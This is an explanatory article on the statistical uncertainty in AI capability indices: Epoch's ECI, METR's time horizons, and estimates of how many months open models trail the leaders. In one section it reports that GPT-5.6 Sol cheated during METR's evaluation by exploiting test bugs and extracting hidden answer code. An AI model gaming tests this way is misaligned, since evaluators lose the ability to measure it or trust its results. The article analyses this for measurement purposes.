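Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes a scale of this kind called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. They treat a whole benchmark roughly the way IRT treats a question:

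score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, α_b, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply as models pass that level. If the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, scores rise more gradually, over a wider range of capability.

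Using total scores lets Ho and colleagues include benchmarks without published question-by-question results. But if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count it twice, even though the questions and answers were the same. Standard least squares also gives a score from a few dozen questions as much weight as one from thousands.

The paper's data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. Epoch AI ran some of the evaluations itself with a consistent setup and took the rest from outside sources whose setups vary. Ho and colleagues drop any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, because such models do little to link benchmarks together. The gaps in the table are not random. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and tries to offset this with its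 own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

The fit uses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Even with complete data, this would not give a unique answer. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a set of common-sense language puzzles called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

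For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The Celsius scale similarly uses the freezing and boiling points of water as its two fixed points. Only the differences between ECI values are meaningful.

The curves fit the data fairly well, but predicted and actual scores typically differ by about 10 percentage points. That is three times the sampling noise in one run of the hypothetical 200-question benchmark, so much of the gap probably has other causes. Some comes from differences in setup, and some from models being better at one kind of work than another, which a single number cannot represent. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

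Scores near the bottom or top of a benchmark's curve have little influence on a model's place on the scale, because a large change in capability there would hardly change the predicted score. In the data Epoch AI published with an earlier edition of the index, 14 models with ECI values from 127 to 134 all scored between 0% and 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The same 14 models scored from 4% to 32% on easier competition problems. Near the top, four models with ECI values from 120 to 126 all scored between 90% and 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

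### Error bars that are not confidence intervals

In the main chart of Ho and colleagues' paper, each model's error bar shows how far its capability can move from the best-fit value before the loss, the quantity that the fit minimises, rises by 5%. The bar is long when the data constrain a model's capability only loosely, either because the model has few scores or because its scores are mostly on the flat parts of the curves. A reader could easily mistake these bars for confidence intervals, but nobody has calculated how often they would contain the true value.

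The 5% is also a share of the total loss across all models. Adding scores for other models increases that total, so each model's bar gets wider even if its own data stay the same. A confidence interval would normally shrink or stay about the same.

As a rough comparison, in an ordinary regression with 1,324 scores and 253 free parameters, a 95% interval for one estimate, with all the others held fixed, would end where the loss had risen by about 0.4%. The chart's bars continue to a 5% rise, so they are probably much wider. Overlapping bars are therefore even weaker evidence that two models are equal than overlapping confidence intervals would be.

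In an appendix, Ho and colleagues test how much their results depend on the method. Choosing a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve. When they repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random, the median growth in capability was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. These checks support the trend much more than they support individual placements, because neighbouring models can change places without affecting the trend.

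Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with those on which they had not. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large, with an average p-value of 0.22. This non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, and 0.12 units is nearly 3 points on the published index. If every model gained that much, comparisons between models would be unaffected, but Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index may place those models too close to the leaders.

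### Which orderings the current intervals leave open

Epoch AI now publishes 90% intervals for the index. These are the values for some of the strongest models in data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
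| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of one another, and each one's score falls inside the other three models' intervals, so any of them could be the strongest. GPT-5.4's interval is entirely below theirs, so it is very probably weaker than all four. The intervals for Terra, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 overlap with those of the models ranked above and below them.

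Some models' positions on the scale are much less certain. Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, has a value of 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. The top of that interval is above GPT-5.4's value, and the bottom is close to the value of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its index by bootstrapping, refitting the index to each resample. It used 500 resamples for the accompanying trend analysis. The uncertainty a bootstrap interval covers depends on what is resampled. Resampling whole benchmarks allows for the chance that a different selection of benchmarks would have favored different models, while resampling individual scores from a fixed list of benchmarks captures less of that uncertainty.

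Whether two models' intervals overlap is only a rough guide to their order, for the same reason as with ordinary scores. Models tested on the same benchmarks share any errors in those benchmarks' estimated difficulties, and a shared error doesn't change which model is ahead. Reporting the fraction of resampled fits in which one model beats another would be more informative. The same fits would also give an interval for the gap between the two models.

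### When an anchor moves

Epoch AI's table gives no intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because the scale fixes them at 130 and 150. Their benchmark scores are as noisy as other models' scores, but that noise appears in the other models' values.

If the fit overestimates GPT-5's capability by 1 point, the distance between the two anchors is 21 points instead of 20, and fixing it at 20 compresses the whole scale by about 5%. A model that belongs at 162.5 gets 161.0, and one that belongs at 140 gets 139.5. An error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability has its largest effect at the low end of the scale.

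If every model's capability had an independent error of 1 point before this rescaling, a model near 140, halfway between the anchors, would have a standard error of 1.2 points afterward. The standard error would be 2.0 points near 162.5 and 3.1 near 100. The published intervals also tend to widen away from the anchors. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, is at 54 and has an interval 39 points wide.

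Noise in the anchors therefore makes strong models' values less certain but has little effect on their order. In the example where GPT-5 is overestimated, all the top models lose about 1.5 points, and the 0.9-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 changes by less than 0.1 points.

### When other models' data change

Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift slightly when results for other models are added. For example, Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onward in their main analysis, then added about 100 earlier scores in the paper's appendix. GPT-5 moved from 2.65 to 2.61 and o3, another OpenAI model, from 2.51 to 2.48, while GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62. The earlier scores had changed the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by 6%.

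The estimated growth rate changed more, falling from 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). The two intervals barely overlap. Ho and colleagues have more confidence in the estimate that excludes the early data, which are sparse.

Larger revisions have happened between editions of the index. The Epoch AI edition with the FrontierMath results used 1,123 scores from 147 models. Both editions fix the same two anchor values:

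| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to last among these four models. Not all of this can be attributed to other models' data, because the four models may also have new scores of their own, and the earlier edition listed separate values for different reasoning settings. Still, the earlier values of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are outside their current 90% intervals. An interval from one edition doesn't account for changes in which benchmarks the index includes or how it treats settings, so quoted ECI values should include their date.

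### Errors in the difficulties

In the linking example, F's place was uncertain partly because the estimate of the second benchmark's difficulty depended on E's scores. Every fitted scale has this problem, called calibration error, and it is worst when few models have taken a benchmark.

Takayama and Shimizu measured calibration error in simulations where they knew the true abilities, difficulties and slopes. They simulated 100 questions and between 25 and 1,000 models. From about 100 models upward, the errors in the difficulties and slopes were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so a fit to 100 models had about three times the error of a fit to 1,000. Running the same models again reduces the noise in their answers, but it doesn't solve this problem because it adds no new models.

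The MMLU fit shows how much this error affects the ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu calculated standard errors for the 22 models that appeared on both of the leaderboards they used, on scales where the reference models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The typical standard error was 0.175 when they treated the questions' difficulties and slopes as exact, and 0.239 when they allowed for errors in them. If the variances from the two sources add, calibration contributed a standard error of 0.16, nearly as much as the noise in the models' answers. The effect varied by subject. In government and politics, the standard error rose from 0.49 to 0.82, while for a set of questions on moral scenarios it hardly changed.

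Adding models helps only up to a point. In another set of simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models and added up to 1,000 more, keeping the original models' answers fixed. This could greatly improve the estimates of the questions' difficulties and slopes, but the estimates of the original models' abilities became only a little more precise, because each model had still answered only 100 questions. Testing more models helps if a benchmark has too few, but once the questions' difficulties are well known, a tester who wants to place one candidate precisely should give it more questions.

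The quality of the added data matters too. For some simulated models, Takayama and Shimizu used the probability the model gave to the correct option, and for others only whether its answer was right or wrong, which is noisier. When they added models with the noisier data to 100 models with the more precise data, the estimates of the questions got worse at first, because the fit weighted both kinds of data equally. The same could happen when an index combines careful evaluations with rough ones.

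Different setups can also shift the scale. The 22 models tended to get higher ability estimates from the leaderboard that recorded right or wrong answers than from the one that recorded probabilities. Much of this difference came from the scoring, because a model that gives the correct option a 60% probability gets 0.6 on the probability leaderboard but full marks on the other if that option is its first choice. A tester who treated the two as the same measurement would mistake a difference between leaderboards for a difference between models.

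For the ECI, calibration is likely to be hardest among the newest models. Only hard benchmarks can separate these models, and the hardest benchmarks are often new, with few scores above the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would tend to place the first models that do well on them too high until more results come in. Each benchmark in the paper has only 35 scores on average, which is few for estimating both a difficulty and a slope. These scores can't be compared directly with the right-or-wrong answers in the simulations, though, because each one averages many questions.

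### False alarms about acceleration

Researchers can use a long series of capability values to test whether AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the leading models' capabilities over time, joined at whichever date fits best. They count this as an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

They tested this on synthetic data, for which they chose the true capabilities. In a typical setup, they simulated 600 models and 30 benchmarks, let each model take a random quarter of the benchmarks, and dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then fitted the index to the remaining scores, as they would with real data. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress for all models within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take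 about four times as long.

Then they generated data in which progress never sped up. The method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. One likely reason is that the method uses the data to pick the date of the break, and a noisy series often has some date at which the line seems to bend.

A warning from this method is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration. Even if the method never misses a real one, a warning at a false-alarm rate of 38% should raise someone's estimate of the chance of an acceleration from 50% to only 72%. Real models with uneven skills could cause further errors, because the synthetic models each had a single capability, as the fit assumes. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

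On the real data, they found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the factor of 2 that they required. Epoch AI's trend analysis, published in September 2026, split the models by type instead of searching for a date. It fitted one line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to 10 earlier or simpler record-setters. The first line rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6, a ratio of about 2.3. This adds somewhat to the evidence of an acceleration because it includes models from several more months. But it isn't independent confirmation, since an Epoch AI report in April 2026 had already found a break when reasoning models arrived.

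## Placing models by the length of the tasks they can finish

A time horizon is a length of time, such as two hours of a skilled person's work, whereas an ECI value has no unit and can be interpreted only by comparison with other models' values. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of this trend shows each model as a single point, but for recent models the upper end of the confidence interval is typically at least four times the lower end.

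### From timed people to a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark each one as passed or failed. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally under the same instructions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

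The AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(β × (ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats the method as a form of Item Response Theory that uses human time as a proxy for difficulty. METR doesn't have to estimate difficulty from other models' answers, so it can fit each model separately. A model's horizon therefore stays the same when someone adds results for other models, unlike its ECI value.

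The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formulas give:

| Task length | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
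| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |
| **80% horizon** | **71 minutes** | **3 hours** |

The middle column is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average over tasks, some of which the model completes more reliably than others. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

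### What the intervals leave open

METR builds its confidence intervals by resampling at three levels. It draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to every draw. The roughly 230 tasks belong to only about 80 families, so resampling families matters for the same reason as clustered standard errors. METR also gives tasks from large families less weight, so a task from a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task that is the only one in its family.

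More attempts per task would hardly narrow these intervals. If GPT-5's success rate on its mixed tasks is 50%, then with six attempts per task, more than nine-tenths of the remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Each estimate falls within the other model's interval. If the two errors were independent, Opus 4.5's true horizon could be anywhere from about half of GPT-5's to four times as long.

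But both models attempted the same tasks, so part of the error is common to both horizons and cancels in their ratio, as in a paired comparison of scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 (on a logarithmic scale), the interval for the ratio would run from 0.7 to 3.1. With a correlation of 0.9, it would run from 1.1 to 2.1. Opus 4.5 would be clearly ahead only if the correlation were above about 0.84. Readers can't work out the correlation from the published intervals, because METR resamples separately for each model. But METR publishes its data, so an outsider could estimate the interval for the ratio by resampling the tasks many times, using the same sample for both models and recording the ratio of their horizons each time.

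When METR moved its evaluations from one testing platform, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, it checked the new software by running five models on the same tasks on both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria (4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes on Inspect (2.8 to 12.4). These intervals overlap widely, but a paired test on the task scores showed that GPT-4o did significantly better on Vivaria, as did OpenAI's o3. METR explains that its intervals include the variation from drawing a new set of tasks, so they overstate how much a model's result would vary on the same tasks.

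### When the tasks change

Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%, from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon therefore went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1.

METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because the intervals describe what could happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR acknowledges the overlap and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. Horizons from the two versions shouldn't go into the same ranking.

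### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's 50% point precisely, a tester needs tasks on both sides of it, including long ones the model usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them. By METR's count, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in spring 2026, at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The words "at least" reflect the limits of the task suite rather than a statistical lower bound, since the interval extends well below 16 hours. With a slope of 1, a model with an 8.5-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of 16-hour tasks and a model with a 55-hour horizon on 77%. On five such tasks, the first would average about two successes and the second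 about four. Shorter tasks help determine the curve, but an estimate that relies on them depends on the curve having the right shape beyond the data. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Critics had found the same weakness lower down the scale. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. Their topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors conceded that a time horizon uses data inefficiently. METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. In a note published by METR (2026), a main author of the paper said that many people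 overstate how precise the measurements are.

A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. In a March 2026 review of its methods, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four machine-learning problems, including one that it solved every time and Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in a small set of tasks.

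### Errors that resampling doesn't catch

A mistake in the analysis is a systematic error, so every resample repeats it. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, exaggerating the distance between them. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

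A 20% change is small compared with intervals that often extend a factor of two in each direction. It matters more when comparing two models, because much of the noise from the choice of tasks is shared and partly cancels, while the penalty raised some models' estimates and lowered others'.

The choice of curve has a larger effect. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which moves its 50% point toward longer tasks. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

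METR also tried other curves. Reasonable choices lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for all models, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. METR notes that the horizons from such alternatives generally stay inside the published intervals, but a reader comparing two models should still check that both horizons come from the same version of the analysis.

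Human completion times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, for the same reason that reference model E's top score is probably too high. Overestimating the length of these tasks would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

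To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure because, in its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes changed nothing and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%.

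An independent reanalysis found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which can make a task look quicker than it is for skilled people in general. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for failed human attempts, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the intervals by 14%. No one has yet combined the two opposing corrections, so the direction of the net error is unclear.

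Errors of this kind affect comparisons between models less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task really took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the ratios between them would stay the same. In the reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. That would distort the time estimates for long tasks more than for short ones and could change the trend.

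### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated cheating (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same basic agent software.

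| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have shown where the model starts to fail.

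None of the three rules shows how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks properly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks will be too easy on average. More runs wouldn't solve this problem. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

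METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

News coverage was less cautious about the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* placed GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This matches the point estimates, but the intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview overlap from 8.5 to 40 hours, and a different rule for handling cheating could reverse their order.

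### Longer and messier tasks

METR revised its tasks again in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored.

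Longer tasks should raise the ceiling that made the Mythos estimate unreliable, but the time humans take to finish them is still estimated, so errors in those times remain. Open-ended tasks also rely on the judgment of human graders, which automatic pass-or-fail scoring avoided. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

Critics also question how well the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real task that a model could complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long. The extrapolations add their own errors, so these ratios don't measure the error in METR's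 published horizons. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that the professionals it timed lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. Its confidence intervals account for how much the results might vary with a new sample of similar tasks, but not for how much they might change with a different kind of work.

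## Turning a placement into months ahead or behind

A gap of 8 points on an index is hard to interpret, so testers often convert it into time and report how many months a model is behind the leading models. Most of these estimates compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through a company's service. Security officials want the figure because it suggests how long defenders have before attackers can run models as capable as today's best on their own machines.

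### From a gap to a number of months

A tester can look up when the leading models first reached the candidate's level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the rule

lag = D − T,

where D is the candidate's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. Alternatively, the tester can divide the gap by the speed at which the leaders improve:

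lag = (leader's level − candidate's level)/(improvement per month).

Suppose that the best scores on the 200-question benchmark in the invented example rise by one point a month. The candidate's 2-point lead over E is then a lead of two months, with a 95% confidence interval from four months behind to eight months ahead. The lead is just as uncertain in months as in points, although "two months ahead" sounds more definite.

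In real data, how far behind a model is depends on which earlier model the tester counts from. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model, on 20 April 2026. Figures that Epoch AI (2026) published in May give it an ECI of 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Taking these three models alone, Kimi K2.6 is 8.4 months behind if the tester counts from GPT-5, which it has matched, and 5.1 months behind if the tester counts from the model it has yet to match, Gemini 3 Pro.

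Dividing the score gap by the rate of improvement gives different answers. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the leader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7. At an improvement rate of 14 points a year, Kimi K2.6 was 5.3 months behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the lag rose to 6.6 months.

Errors enter at each step:

- **The candidate's level** is noisy, like any score.
- **The leaders' levels** are noisy too, and a model that sets a record has probably been lucky, as E was. The leaders therefore seem to reach each level a little too early, which makes lags too long.
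- **The trend line** may have the wrong slope. If the leaders really improve 20% more slowly than the tester thinks, a lag of eight months becomes ten.
- **Release dates** show when a developer published a model, which may be long after the developer had it working.
- **The choice of leading models** moves the frontier itself. Epoch AI counts only models with enough public results for an ECI value, and warns that it may understate the lag, because closed developers do not always release their best models.

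### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, applied this kind of conversion to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released as an open model in April 2026. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading US models.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To rule out a faulty setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then reported scores on nine benchmarks in five domains:

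| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | none |
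| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **Fitted capability, with 95% interval** | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hacking challenges, and PortBench involves rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges is an estimate, because CAISI had results for only some of them and used the statistical fit to fill in the rest. The estimate adds no evidence beyond the challenges V4 Pro attempted, and its accuracy depends on how typical those challenges are of the full set.

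The last row comes from a larger fit of 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI used the simplest version of IRT, without slopes, and weighted the five domains equally, as well as the benchmarks within each domain. Every 200 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 14, so GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

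CAISI converted the 800 points to a date by finding the US model that V4 Pro most resembled, which was GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro.

### How many months the noise is worth

V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for the gap is √(28² + 46²), or 54 points. The interval then runs from −3 to 105, so the two models could be equally capable. But they took mostly the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent, and a correlation of only 0.12 would narrow the interval enough to exclude zero.

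Converting points into months requires a rate of improvement. CAISI's table has no value for GPT-5, but if GPT-5 is at about 800, like V4 Pro, the US leaders gained 460 points between August 2025 and GPT-5.5's release in April 2026. That is roughly 54 points a month, so V4 Pro's margin of ± 28 points equals about half a month. If GPT-5's estimate has a similar margin, the comparison is uncertain by about 0.7 months. The rate can only convert the error bars into months. It can't confirm the lag, because it was calculated from the same eight and a half months.

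Progress may also have been uneven. The gain from 800 points in August to Opus 4.6's 999 in February was only 33 points a month, and at that rate ± 28 points corresponds to 0.8 months. The reported noise is less than a month in all of these calculations.

The reported intervals are much narrower than the uncertainty about general capability, which also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 ± 39 points on CAISI's scale, a gap far too large to be noise. Across the nine benchmarks, its lead ranges from −5 to +17 percentage points and averages 4.8. Treating the nine as a sample of possible benchmarks, as Neuhof and Benjamini did with the subjects in MMLU, gives a 95% interval from −2 to 11 points. Averaging within each domain first gives a lead of 7.7 points and an interval from −3 to 19. Both intervals include zero, but the check is rough because CAISI did not pick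 its benchmarks at random and a plain average makes differences near 100% look small. Still, a different selection of equally reasonable benchmarks could plausibly have put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old.

### Two months or eight

According to CAISI, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report. Those two models had come out about two months earlier. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months.

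The two suites therefore give lags six months apart, about eight times the 0.7 months of noise. CAISI has good reasons to prefer its own suite. It committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas a developer can choose which results to publish. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are also not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have tuned V4 Pro to them.

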